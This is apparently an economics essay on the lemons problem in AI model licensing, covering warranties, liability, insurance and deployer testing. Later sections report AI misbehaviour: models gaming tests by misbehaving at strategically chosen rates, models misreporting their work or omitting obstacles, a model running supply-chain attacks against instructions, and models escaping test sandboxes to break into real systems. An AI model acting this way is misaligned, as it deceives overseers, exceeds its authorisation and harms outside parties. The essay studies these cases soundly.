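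Inspecting at random should save money, but if an expert can always tell which model is running, there is always a cheaper contract. The deployer can inspect less often and offer a larger bonus. For example, it could inspect one year in ten and pay $1.5 million if it finds the careful model, or inspect one year in 1,000 and pay $150 million. The bonus averages $150,000 a year in both cases, but the second contract spends less on inspection. In practice, no developer would rely on a customer to pay $150 million.

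Garbuz and colleagues show that a best contract exists again if the deployer cannot promise how often it will inspect, or if the supplier can never earn more after an inspection than it would have earned without one. Under the second rule, a deployer that pays $420,000 unless it catches the careless model, and nothing if it does, has to inspect in at least 36 per cent of years.

### Failures that are rare, ruinous or hard to trace

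Contracts based on test results become impractical when failures are very rare. If failures were 1,000 times rarer in the running example, the careful and careless models would both pass the 1,000-conversation test at least 99.9 per cent of the time, and the bonus needed to reward care would be about $167 million.

A warranty doesn't need a test, so it can still work in principle. If each failure were also 1,000 times more expensive, the careless developer would pay $2 million about once a decade, and its expected bill would still be $200,000 a year. But the developer must be liable for that payment and able to make it. Suppose the contract caps liability at a year's fees, as Anthropic's terms do, and the fee is $440,000. Carelessness then adds only about $40,000 a year to the developer's expected bill, while it saves $150,000. Even without a cap, a developer with less than about $1.67 million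 to lose would still save money by being careless, because bankruptcy would limit what it paid.

A large developer can pay $2 million for a failure. With 1,000 careless licences, it would pay that about 100 times a year, which it could hardly ignore. However, its customers all use the same model, and if one flaw caused a failure at all 1,000 in the same week, the developer would owe $2 billion, against annual fees of $440 million.

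Failures that nobody can trace to the model also weaken a warranty. If the deployer could prove that the model caused a failure in only half of the cases, carelessness would save the developer $150,000 and add only $90,000 in compensation. The contract could make up for this by requiring the developer to pay $3,333 for each proven failure. But each failure loses the deployer only $2,000, so it would profit whenever it could blame the model. It would then have little reason to prevent failures and some incentive to report false ones.

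A contract between two companies also leaves out harm to everyone else. Suppose a careful developer could eliminate its last ten failures for $100,000 a year. That would save it only $20,000 in compensation to the deployer, so it wouldn't. If each failure also cost an end user $15,000, the precaution would be worth $170,000 to the deployer and users together. The developer will take it only if users can make someone pay for their losses.

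### What liability law adds

End users can sue companies with which they have no contract, but negligence law normally requires them to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and the developer holds the evidence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that American courts borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from product defect law. If a model behaved much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety that people were entitled to expect, the victim could put the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. An assistant that tricked a customer out of her savings might meet this standard. Ramakrishnan would also let people claim for purely financial or emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

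This would help with the part of the information gap that most hinders victims, because the bad behaviour itself would count as evidence. It would help less with routine errors. A model that misstates a refund policy once in 10,000 conversations may be as good as anyone could reasonably expect, and a jury might well reach that conclusion.

De Chiara and colleagues explain that the revised EU Product Liability Directive goes further by applying strict liability to AI products, so an injured person doesn't have to prove fault. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, which would have made it easier to prove fault for a broader range of damage.

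A licence can undo some of this. If a user successfully sued the developer over an application the deployer had built, an agreement like OpenAI's 2025 one could let the developer recover the damages from the deployer. The user would still be compensated, but the developer would have no more reason to take care than before. A rule that makes developers liable to users therefore works best if it also limits their freedom to recover damages from deployers.

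Ramakrishnan's main reservation is that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, a problem he thinks no change in liability rules can fully solve. A warranty that makes the developer pay for every failure, regardless of what it knew, gives it a good reason to look for flaws, because fixing each one saves it money. But it also has a reason to withhold records that would connect its model to a failure. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

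### Whether the developer or the user should pay

De Chiara and colleagues built a model to compare liability for the AI developer with liability for the professional who uses its product. For example, a doctor must choose between a safe treatment and a risky one that might harm the patient, and can ask an AI system which to use. The developer privately decides how much to spend on accuracy. The doctor can't observe that spending but can pay to check the system's answer. The check sometimes misses an error. Doctors also care about their reputations, so they dislike harming a patient even if someone else pays for the harm.

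If the doctor is liable, she checks answers and takes risks as much as she should, but the developer has no reason to spend money on accuracy. If the developer is liable, it spends more on accuracy, and the doctor checks less. Making the doctor liable is better only when checking is critical. Once the technology is accurate enough to use without checks, the developer should be liable, so the best rule can change as models improve.

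Some results are less intuitive. Liability for the developer can make doctors use AI less, because a doctor who knows she won't bother to check may fear for her reputation. Better basic technology can do harm if it leads people to stop checking too early. If people become better at checking, the developer may make its system less accurate. De Chiara and colleagues also considered making the developer liable only if the user had supervised the system properly. This leaves even fewer cases in which the user should be liable, but a court would need to establish how well the user had supervised, which is often hard to prove.

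With the $30,000 reviewer who catches half of all serious failures, the careless model would create $120,000 a year for the two companies together, compared with $80,000 for the careful model alone. But a deployer with a full warranty wouldn't hire the reviewer, so the warranty would lead the companies to choose the careful model alone, even though it is worth less. The same would happen with any reviewer at that price who caught more than 30 per cent of failures.

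That calculation leaves out the end users, who would suffer 50 failures a year with the careless model and the reviewer, and ten with the careful model. If each failure cost users more than $1,000 that nobody repaid, the careful model would be better overall. The case for making developers pay is therefore strongest when reviewers miss most failures and much of the harm falls on people outside the contract.

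### Insurance

An insurer could pay for failures that a developer can't afford, and could also cover deployers whose licence gives them no protection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under ordinary policies for cyber attacks, professional errors and general liability, where insurers neither mention it nor charge for it. Some insurers have noticed and begun to exclude AI. Many of the report's contributors work in insurance and stand to gain if the market grows, but their account of insurers' preparations is unflattering. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey described their governance of autonomous agents as mature.

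Insurers also face adverse selection. Suppose an insurer offers to cover all the warranty payments in the running example, and half of its customers are careful developers. Expected claims are $20,000 a year for a careful developer and $200,000 for a careless one, so an insurer that can't tell them apart must charge at least $110,000. At a licence fee of $500,000, a careful developer would lose $10,000 a year with this insurance and earn $80,000 without it. It therefore declines, as healthy people do in Akerlof's account of medical insurance, and the premium rises to $200,000. The outcome would be worse if careful developers had to insure, perhaps because deployers required it. At the average premium, a careless developer would earn $140,000 a year while a careful one lost $10,000, so the warranty would no longer reward care.

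Insurers usually respond with a deductible, the amount a customer pays before cover begins. To keep a developer careful in the running example, the deductible would have to be just over $170,000 a year, far more than a careful developer expects to pay. An insurer can safely cover smaller losses in full only if it can judge how careful the developer is.

An insurer may be better placed to do that than most deployers, since it can spread the cost of testing over many customers. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers base prices partly on performance tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Past claims are a poor basis for prices because the length of task that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so the claims soon describe obsolete systems. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to pool incident records. They cite as a precedent the Closed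 Claims Project, which used shared data on medical malpractice to improve practices and helped bring about a sharp fall in deaths.

Even with better testing, many of an insurer's customers could suffer failures at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so a defect in one model could produce claims across the insurer's whole business. Trout and colleagues advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by failures of upstream model providers. A deployer whose licence offers no safety warranty could not then insure against the failures that the developer had declined to cover.

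Proposals for covering the largest disasters include a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose money if a disaster occurs) and government backstops. Members of a mutual would pay for one another's failures, so they would have reason to inspect one another, and they have the expertise to do it. A government backstop would cover part of the cost of developers' worst failures, and the government would then need its own way to tell which developers had been careful.

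## The view that deployers can test the model directly

Deployers can usually test a model before they sign a contract, contrary to what the lemons argument assumes. A company choosing a model for customer service can send each candidate a few thousand customer questions from its own records and judge the answers. If the company learns enough about safety this way, it has less need for the developer's disclosures, certificates and warranties.

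### Why a model is easier to test than a car

A deployer can test a model more thoroughly than a buyer can test a used car on a short drive or an employer can assess a job applicant in a two-hour interview. Unlike the applicant, a model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, and it starts each one from the same state unless someone gives it the conversation history. The deployer can run its own cases before buying a licence and again after every update. It can therefore learn about the model's hidden type by sampling its behaviour.

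*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this idea to safety. It runs a model repeatedly through an API, treats each answer as an independent trial, and uses the failure rate to predict how many failures would occur in sustained use.

Many tests are designed to find faults rather than to estimate how often a system will fail. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults in order to fix them, from acceptance testing, which samples ordinary use to estimate the failure rate. The number of faults that testers find is a poor guide to that rate, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a classic study of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years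 of use. Over 50 years of use, fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure, whereas fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten.

A model's failure rate also depends on who is using it, so two companies that license the same model can see different rates because their customers ask different things. A hospital can estimate how often the model will get a discharge letter wrong by testing it on a sample of the hospital's own letters, but not from the developer's benchmark score.

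### Testing in the running example

Suppose half of all developers are careful. Without tests, the deployer will pay at most $390,000, so careful developers, whose costs are $400,000, leave the market.

Now suppose the deployer runs 1,000 test conversations on a model and sees no serious failure. A careful model does this well 90 per cent of the time and a careless one 37 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is careful rises from 0.5 to

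0.905 / (0.905 + 0.368) = 0.71

That is above the 5/9 that careful developers need, so they can trade again, though 248 clean tests would be enough. The table shows what happens as the deployer demands more clean tests. The figures exclude the cost of testing and assume that the deployer pays the full expected value of any model that passes.

| Clean tests required | Careful models that pass | Careless models that pass | Passing models that are careful | Most the deployer will pay | Careful developer's average profit |
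|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 248 | 98% | 78% | 56% | $400,000 | $0 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 71% | $428,000 | $25,000 |
| 3,000 | 74% | 5% | 94% | $469,000 | $51,000 |
| 10,000 | 37% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | $480,000 | $29,000 |

After 3,000 clean tests, the deployer can be 94 per cent sure that it has a careful model. But 26 per cent of careful models fail a test of this length, because even a careful model goes wrong once in 10,000 conversations. The average profit in the last column counts a failed test as a lost sale. It peaks at about 3,400 tests and then falls, as lost sales begin to outweigh the higher price.

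The deployer can reduce this trade-off by accepting models that fail once. A careless model is ten times as likely to fail in any conversation, so one failure cancels out the evidence from about 2,560 clean conversations. A model that fails once in 3,000 tests is therefore still careful with probability 0.60, and the deployer can pay up to $408,000 for it, which covers a careful developer's costs. Under this rule, 96 per cent of careful models can be sold. After two failures the probability falls to 0.13, and the most the deployer can pay no longer covers those costs.

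These probabilities all depend on the share of developers who are careful. If one in ten were careful, 3,000 clean tests would raise the probability that a given developer is careful to only 0.62.

### The rule of three

Real models don't come in two types with known failure rates. A deployer that knows nothing about the rate can still work out an upper limit. If a model fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence. For small *p*, the answer is close to

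*p* = 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three thousand clean tests put the limit at one failure in 1,000, which is the careless model's rate. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 conversations takes 30,000 clean tests, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes three million. If each test conversation costs $2 to run and check, those tests would cost $60,000 and $6 million respectively. The larger sum is more than 12 times what the careful model is worth to the deployer in a year. The hospital in the earlier example handles 40,000 requests a year, so three million tests would take 75 years' worth of its own cases.

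Passing the test is also hard. A model with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 conversations has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. To pass about three-quarters of the time, a model needs a failure rate ten times lower, or one in 100,000.

Measuring a failure rate takes more tests than putting a limit on it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, gives the number of random tests needed as

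*n* ≥ (*z*/*d*)² *p̂*

where *p̂* is the measured failure rate, *d* is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. To measure the careless model's rate to within half its value either way, the deployer would need about 15,000 tests. The careful model would need about 150,000.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to estimate the chance that the next batch of tasks will all succeed, which is closer to what a deployer wants to know. If the deployer starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after 3,000 clean tests the chance of a year of 100,000 conversations without a serious failure is only about 3 per cent. Although a clean test of that size is good evidence that the model does not fail often, it is very weak evidence that no serious failure will occur.

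Zhao lists the assumptions behind such calculations. The test cases must resemble real use in what customers ask and how often they ask it. Whoever judges the answers must be able to recognise a failure. The results must be independent, so 1,000 rewordings of the same ten questions may be worth far fewer than 1,000 independent tests. The model and its settings must not change afterwards. A deployer with good records of past conversations can meet the first condition fairly well, but one launching a new kind of product has to guess what its customers will ask.

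### Concentrating on the likely failures

Failures often cluster in particular kinds of request, and a deployer that knows which kinds needs fewer tests. Suppose that refund disputes make up 1 per cent of the conversations in the running example and cause all the serious failures. The careless model then fails in 1 in 10 disputes and the careful model in 1 in 100. The deployer would learn as much from 30 test disputes as from 3,000 ordinary conversations, and would spend $60 instead of $6,000.

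Zhao describes a general version called importance sampling. The tester runs risky cases more often than they occur in real use, then gives each result less weight to correct for this. The estimate is unbiased if the tester knows how common each kind of case is and leaves none out. For example, a deployer that tested only refund disputes would learn nothing about failures in other kinds of cases.

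*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found this kind of clustering when it measured how often language models fail on benchmarks they nearly always get right. It also shows the limits of brute-force testing. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999 per cent, or one failure in 100,000. On some groups of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had no failures in 100,000 runs. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with a failure rate of three in 100,000, so establishing five nines would take 300,000 runs without a failure.

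### A seller that expects to be tested

The calculations so far assume that each developer's behavior is fixed. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry*, study a seller that offers several models and decides after receiving an order whether to deliver the one it promised. The buyer sets in advance the lowest test result it will accept, and can test the delivered model on its own data before paying.

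Suppose the deployer in the running example orders the careful model for $420,000. An honest seller still earns $20,000 and a cheat $170,000, but now only if the deployer accepts the delivery. If the deployer rejects it, the seller earns nothing and has no supply costs, so the seller's average earnings depend on the test.

| Test | Honest seller | Cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 conversations, one failure allowed | $19,000 | $34,000 |
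| 3,000 conversations, no failures allowed | $15,000 | $8,000 |
| 10,000 conversations, four failures allowed | $20,000 | $5,000 |

The lenient rule made sense when developers couldn't change type, but when they can, it gives them a reason to cheat, because a 20 per cent chance of earning $170,000 is worth more on average than a near-certain $20,000. Li and colleagues call such a test economical but ineffective. In their model, a seller facing this kind of test always delivers its worst product, and the buyer rejects everything.

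Even an effective test doesn't stop all cheating. If the seller were always honest, the deployer would save money by not testing, and the seller could then cheat safely. So the deployer tests at random, and the seller cheats at random. If the 10,000-conversation test costs $20,000, the formulas in Li and colleagues imply that the deployer tests 91 per cent of deliveries and the seller cheats on 17 per cent. If automated checking reduced the cost to $2,000, the deployer would test just as often, but the seller would cheat on only 2 per cent.

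Cheaper testing also helps the seller. The deployer would pay up to about $456,000 with the $20,000 test and up to about $478,000 with the $2,000 test. A careful developer therefore has a reason to make its model easy to test.

A low price can undermine the threat of testing. Li and colleagues give the example of a model worth 1,000 to the buyer and priced at 10, and an inferior one worth 11 and priced at 9. Testing costs almost nothing, but a buyer who paid 10 would still accept the inferior model because it is worth 11. The seller knows this and always delivers the inferior model, so the buyer does best to order that one for 9. In the running example, testing a $420,000 order can save the deployer at most $120,000, the gap between the fee and the value of the careless model. If the fee were below $300,000, testing would save nothing. A deployer with another supplier ready should be less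 vulnerable, because it could reject a bad delivery and get a better model elsewhere.

### When the model itself may want to pass

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses tests of an AI that may have goals of its own. In its model, the agent is the AI, not the company that developed it, and the principal is whoever decides whether to use the AI. The principal can't fine the AI or pay it a bonus, and can only test it before deciding.

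The AI chooses between a good action and a bad one. The principal gains *G* from the good action and loses 1 from the bad one. An aligned AI has the same payoffs as the principal. A misaligned one gains *R* from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. If the principal doesn't use the AI, both get zero. A misaligned AI that could detect tests would behave well until they were over, so the principal would learn nothing from them.

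The principal has an advantage because it controls what the AI remembers. It can reset the AI after each test or run many identical copies, and make the tests look like the real task. The AI then cannot distinguish tests from real use or tell how many tests it has already taken, which economists call imperfect recall. It must therefore take any given action with the same probability every time.

Suppose the principal runs *N* tests and uses the AI only if it behaves well in all of them. If a misaligned AI chooses the good action with probability γ, its expected payoff is

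γᴺ × [*R*(1 − γ) − γ]

The first part is its chance of passing, and the second is what it gets once it is in use. If it always behaves well, it will pass but never get what it wants. If it always behaves badly, it will never be used. Its best choice lies in between:

γ = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1)

An AI that gains nine times as much from the bad action as it loses from the good one has a 45 per cent chance of behaving well, and so passing, if it faces a single test. With ten tests, it has an 82 per cent chance of behaving well in each but only a 13 per cent chance of passing them all. With 50 tests, the chance of passing them all is 0.2 per cent. More tests make the AI more cautious in each one, but γ, its probability of behaving well in a given test, never rises above *R*/(*R* + 1), which is 90 per cent here, so a long enough series will almost certainly expose it. Chen and colleagues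 call this the screening effect.

The tests also improve a misaligned AI's behaviour in use. After passing ten tests, it still behaves well 82 per cent of the time, because it can't tell that the tests are over.

The principal may even prefer discipline to screening. If *G* is 1, an AI that behaves well 90 per cent of the time is worth 0.8 to the principal, which is better than having no AI. The principal could promise to use any AI that behaves well in just under 90 per cent of a very large number of tests, and a misaligned AI would find it worthwhile to meet that standard. This works when *R* × *G* is greater than 1, but only if the principal can commit to the rule. Without a commitment, a principal that expected the AI to behave this well would use it whatever the tests showed, so the AI would have no reason to behave well. The principal can still screen, but on average it can do no better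 than if it knew which AIs were misaligned and used only the others.

Memory matters most when the principal can't commit to a number of tests in advance. If the AI remembers its earlier tests, the principal can keep it uncertain by choosing the number at random. But at some point a misaligned AI will be sure to choose the bad action, and a principal that suspects this will refuse to use the AI at that point, whatever number it drew. The AI can foresee this refusal, which makes the tests worthless, though they remain useful if the AI's recall is imperfect.

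Chen and colleagues also let the AI notice clues about where it is. Screening still works with enough tests, provided every clue the AI could see in use also sometimes appears in a test. Models that recognise tests and behave differently are a separate problem.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which passing every test is much weaker evidence of safety if the AI chooses how often to misbehave. A company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times before using it 10,000 times, and initially thinks it 50 per cent likely to be misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in a fixed 1 per cent of tasks, a clean record would reduce that probability to less than one in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that chose its own rate, and was indifferent between writing secure code and not being used, would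 write insecure code in about one task in 1,000. It would pass all the tests 37 per cent of the time and, if used, write insecure code about ten times. After a clean record, the company should therefore still think the assistant about 27 per cent likely to be misaligned.

The theory applies only to tasks that the principal can simulate convincingly and judge accurately, and only if a bad action in a test does no real harm. Chen and colleagues cite mathematical proofs as an example of work that is easy to judge. They doubt that long-term planning would qualify, and suspect that the most valuable tasks may often be the hardest to simulate and judge. In *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment*, the economics blog Marginal Revolution welcomed the model for making successful alignment look more likely, but that follows only for tasks that meet these conditions.

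Most failures in the running example can be measured without this theory. A model that misquotes a refund policy once in 1,000 conversations isn't adjusting its behavior to pass a test, so ordinary sampling will measure the error rate. The theory also doesn't offer a way to test the developer, which remembers every previous deal and can't be reset.

### What testing does to the other remedies

Testing makes other evidence less valuable. Without testing, a certificate proving that a developer is careful would raise the price of its model by up to $180,000. If the model has passed 1,000 tests without a failure, the certificate adds at most $52,000, and after 3,000 it adds at most $11,000. A careless developer then has less reason to get a certificate dishonestly, but a careful developer also has less reason to pay for an audit.

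Direct testing benefits new developers most. In Shapiro's account of reputation, a careful entrant lost $150,000 on its first licence. If half of all entrants are careful, an entrant whose model passed 3,000 tests without a failure could charge up to $469,000 straight away.

Disclosure becomes more useful in one respect when deployers can test the model themselves, because a developer that reveals the model's weak spots shows them where to aim their tests. A deployer might then need 30 tests instead of 3,000. Audits with inside access can also check things that questioning the model would not reveal, such as how the developer handles incidents.

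Contracts can also be based on test results, which are a better measure than a year's failures, and a more accurate test lowers the bonus needed to keep a developer careful. Under such a contract, unlike a full warranty, the deployer bears its own losses, so it still has a reason to keep its refund rules up to date. But a test measures the model only on the day it is run. The 10,000-conversation test costs $20,000, so repeating it after each of six updates a year would cost $120,000, twice the $60,000 the deployer gains from a $420,000 licence. The deployer would probably have to run a small test after most updates and save the full one for major changes.

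For the rarest failures, a warranty still has the advantage, because it doesn't depend on a test.

### Who should pay for the tests

If 1,000 deployers each spent $20,000 testing the same model, they would spend $20 million in total and duplicate much of the work. If they split the cost of a single $20,000 test, each would pay $20.

The duplication is less wasteful if the deployers pool their results. If 1,000 deployers each ran 1,000 conversations and none saw a serious failure, the combined results would put the upper limit at three failures in a million. No single deployer could afford enough tests to show that. The pooled limit is informative for each deployer only to the extent that their uses are alike. A low average could hide a high failure rate for one deployer, perhaps a debt adviser among online shops, whose customers ask the questions that the model gets wrong. Deployers could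 share tests of the uses they have in common and each pay for tests of their other uses.

Each deployer also has an incentive to wait for someone else to pay for testing. A trade association could charge its members for a shared test, but it would have to keep the results from outsiders, or deployers would have no reason to join. It would also have to keep the questions private because, as Kovařík and colleagues point out, models train on much of the internet and may be able to recognise any published benchmark.

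A government evaluator could avoid the problem by paying for the tests out of taxes and publishing the results. It could also look for harm to people outside the contract, which a deployer has little reason to pay to discover. But it wouldn't have each deployer's cases, so it could replace only the testing that deployers have in common. If it were the only tester, its mistakes would affect every deployer.

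### How deployers test in practice

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who build software on models that others trained. They analysed interviews with 16 of these developers, surveyed another 86, and classified 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses.

Interviewees mentioned testing more often than any other safety practice, and 14 of the 16 described some form of it. In the survey, 84 per cent said they tested for harmful or unreliable model behaviour regularly or as a priority, and 73 per cent said the same of misuse. But the quality of testing varied a great deal. Some interviewees combined automated scores with human review, while one described picking some questions at random and checking whether the answers were safe. If that interviewee used 20 questions, the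 careless model in the running example would pass 98 per cent of the time.

Most of this testing also came too late to help deployers choose a supplier. Only five interviewees described looking into a model's background, such as research papers or benchmark results, and eight relied on the supplier to follow safe practices, often because of its reputation. Gao and colleagues judged that developers did too little when selecting models and considerably more once they were building the product. Tests at that stage can still find faults to fix, but the deployer has already committed time and money to one supplier and is less likely to reject it.

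The survey suggests that deployers don't test more thoroughly because they lack the tools and resources. Eighty-five per cent of respondents agreed that they lacked suitable benchmarks and measures, 83 per cent that they lacked staff, and 74 per cent that they lacked money or time. One interviewee said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough." Poor documentation and staff shortages tied as the most serious difficulty, which supports the idea that deployers need disclosure to test well. Gao and colleagues suggest a tiered, automated certification scheme, which would spare small companies some of the work.

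The study probably overstates how carefully deployers test. The answers are self-reported, and only 17 of the 667 people the researchers contacted through Hugging Face booked an interview, so those who took part may care more about safety than most. But only about one in ten of the systems they described was safety-critical, and hospitals or banks may test more carefully.

Unreliable models contributed to half of the 874 incidents. The database doesn't show how many of those deployers had tested, so this figure isn't evidence of whether testing works. About 31 per cent of the incidents involved people using a system irresponsibly or for something it wasn't designed to do, such as dismissing employees on its advice alone. A deployer that tests only the uses it has planned for will miss these failures.

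## Does the developer know more than the deployer?

Adverse selection requires a seller that knows something the buyer doesn't. Developers run more tests than deployers and see the results first, but their own models often surprise them. A developer that can't tell whether its model is safe also can't tell whether deployers undervalue it, so undervaluation gives it no reason to leave the market.

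### When neither side knows the type

In the running example, when half of all developers are careful, a deployer will pay up to $390,000. Careful developers leave because they know they need $400,000 to cover their costs. Suppose instead that no developer knows whether it is careful or what its costs will be. Each then expects to spend $325,000, the average of $400,000 for a careful developer and $250,000 for a careless one. At any fee between $325,000 and $390,000, both the developer and the deployer expect to gain, so trade continues.

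The companies only have to decide who carries the risk. At a fee of $390,000, the deployer gains $90,000 if the model turns out to be careful and loses $90,000 if it doesn't. A warranty would move that risk to the developer, which is usually the larger company. But a developer that has sold one model to 1,000 customers gains or loses on all of them at once, whereas a deployer that uses several developers' models can spread its risk. Moral hazard is also no lower when neither company knows at signing whether the model is careful.

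It is unrealistic to assume that developers know nothing about their models' safety, since a company knows roughly what it spent on safety even if it doesn't know how careful the resulting model is. Suppose that spending $400,000 produces a careful model 95 per cent of the time, and spending $250,000 produces a careless one 95 per cent of the time. The expensive model is worth $471,000 on average and the cheap one $309,000. If half of developers choose each, deployers still offer $390,000, and the bigger spenders still leave the market because that is less than they spent.

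So the lemons problem can arise even if developers know only how much care they took. It then costs the two companies $12,000 a year on each licence instead of $30,000, because the extra spending no longer guarantees a better model. If spending produced the expected type less than about 92 per cent of the time, care wouldn't repay its cost to the two companies.

### Cases in which the developer knew first

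In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model misreported what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". No customer could have known this before OpenAI announced it. But OpenAI's knowledge was also incomplete, because it still had to investigate the cause, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

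Nearly two months later, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its system card, in which OpenAI admits that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Deployers therefore know that the new model is worse than GPT-6 Astra in this respect, but they can't tell from Jain's remark how bad a model must be for OpenAI to hold it back.

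Developers and selected testers can also run a model without its usual filters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran GPT-6 Astra this way in simulated security exercises before its release and recorded whether it attacked outside software that the exercises didn't cover. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

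The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published on release day, 3 September, reports AISI's findings, but not in the seven-point overview at the top. In that overview, OpenAI wrote that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. A later section reports attacks in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly, but gives no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. On 28 September, AISI announced that Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A deployer that had read only the overview would have had an incomplete picture for the 25 days between the release and AISI's announcement.

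These results overstate the risk to an ordinary customer, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks. AISI also warned that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. But the results show how much might depend on those safeguards, which would matter to a deployer if OpenAI later loosened them.

### Cases in which nobody knew

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which the company's models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April.

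The models were not supposed to have internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which supplied the test environment, knew that the connection was open. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either. So for about three months, Anthropic had no private knowledge of these incidents to hide from its customers.

Anthropic had the transcripts, which its customers didn't. It began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It also learned that one of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, had continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model had stopped. The company ran these tests without its usual safeguards, which it says would have blocked the behaviour. Even so, a deployer choosing between models would have wanted to know that they had behaved differently.

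Help Net Security also reports that an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, which the Australian prime minister confirmed in September.

Sometimes the organisation running a model finds the problem. AISI investigated one of its own security exercises and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. OpenAI says that AISI had switched on internet access and disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's filters, but intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks.

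Developers and deployers may know equally little about a model's safety at release, but this may not last long. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra in which the model operates tools. Even if failures were 1,000 times rarer than in the running example, a developer with 1,000 licences would see about 100 a year from a careless model and about ten from a careful one. If it recognised each failure, it would know within a few months whether its model was careless or careful, long before any single deployer could. The developer could therefore know much more than the deployer by the time their contract came up for renewal.

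### What deployers know about use

Deployers know who their users are, what those users ask and what harm a mistake would do, and a developer's own tests may not reflect this. In the Astra system card, OpenAI estimated how often Astra would misbehave by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It counted 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautioned that the result was more useful for judging risk inside OpenAI than for customers, who use the model differently.

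A deployer's private knowledge can cause adverse selection in the other direction when a developer offers to pay for failures. Suppose everyone knows that a model is careful. Half of its deployers have ordinary customers and would see ten failures a year. The other half handle disputed debts and would see 40, costing them $80,000. The developer can't tell the two groups apart.

A full warranty would cost the developer $50,000 a year on average. It would have to charge $470,000 to earn the same $20,000 it earns from an ordinary $420,000 licence. An ordinary deployer would gain $30,000 with the warranty and $60,000 without it, so it would turn the warranty down. With only the debt advisers left, the fee would rise to $500,000, which is all that the service is worth, and nobody would gain from the warranty.

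This gives developers an innocent reason for selling models "as is". They may refuse to pay for failures because they have doubts about how customers will use the model, even when they are sure of the model itself. A warranty would be worth more to deployers who weren't sure that the model was careful, because it would also protect them against getting a careless one.

### Reasons not to find out

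A developer may choose not to find out how safe its model is. Suppose that half of developers are careful, none knows whether it is one of them, and a test costing $5,000 per licence would tell it. If the law makes developers publish every result they have, a silent developer must be untested, and deployers will pay it the average value of $390,000. A developer that takes the test can charge $480,000 if it proves careful and $300,000 if it doesn't. Those prices also average $390,000, so testing would leave the developer $5,000 per licence worse off on average.

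Without that law, a silent developer might be hiding a bad result. If deployers still paid silent developers $390,000, a developer could test in secret, publish a good result and withhold a bad one, receiving $435,000 on average before the cost of the test. Every developer would want to do this, so unravelling would follow. Deployers would pay a silent developer only $300,000, and developers would have to test and publish to get more.

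| Average fee, less the cost of any test | Developer tests | Developer doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
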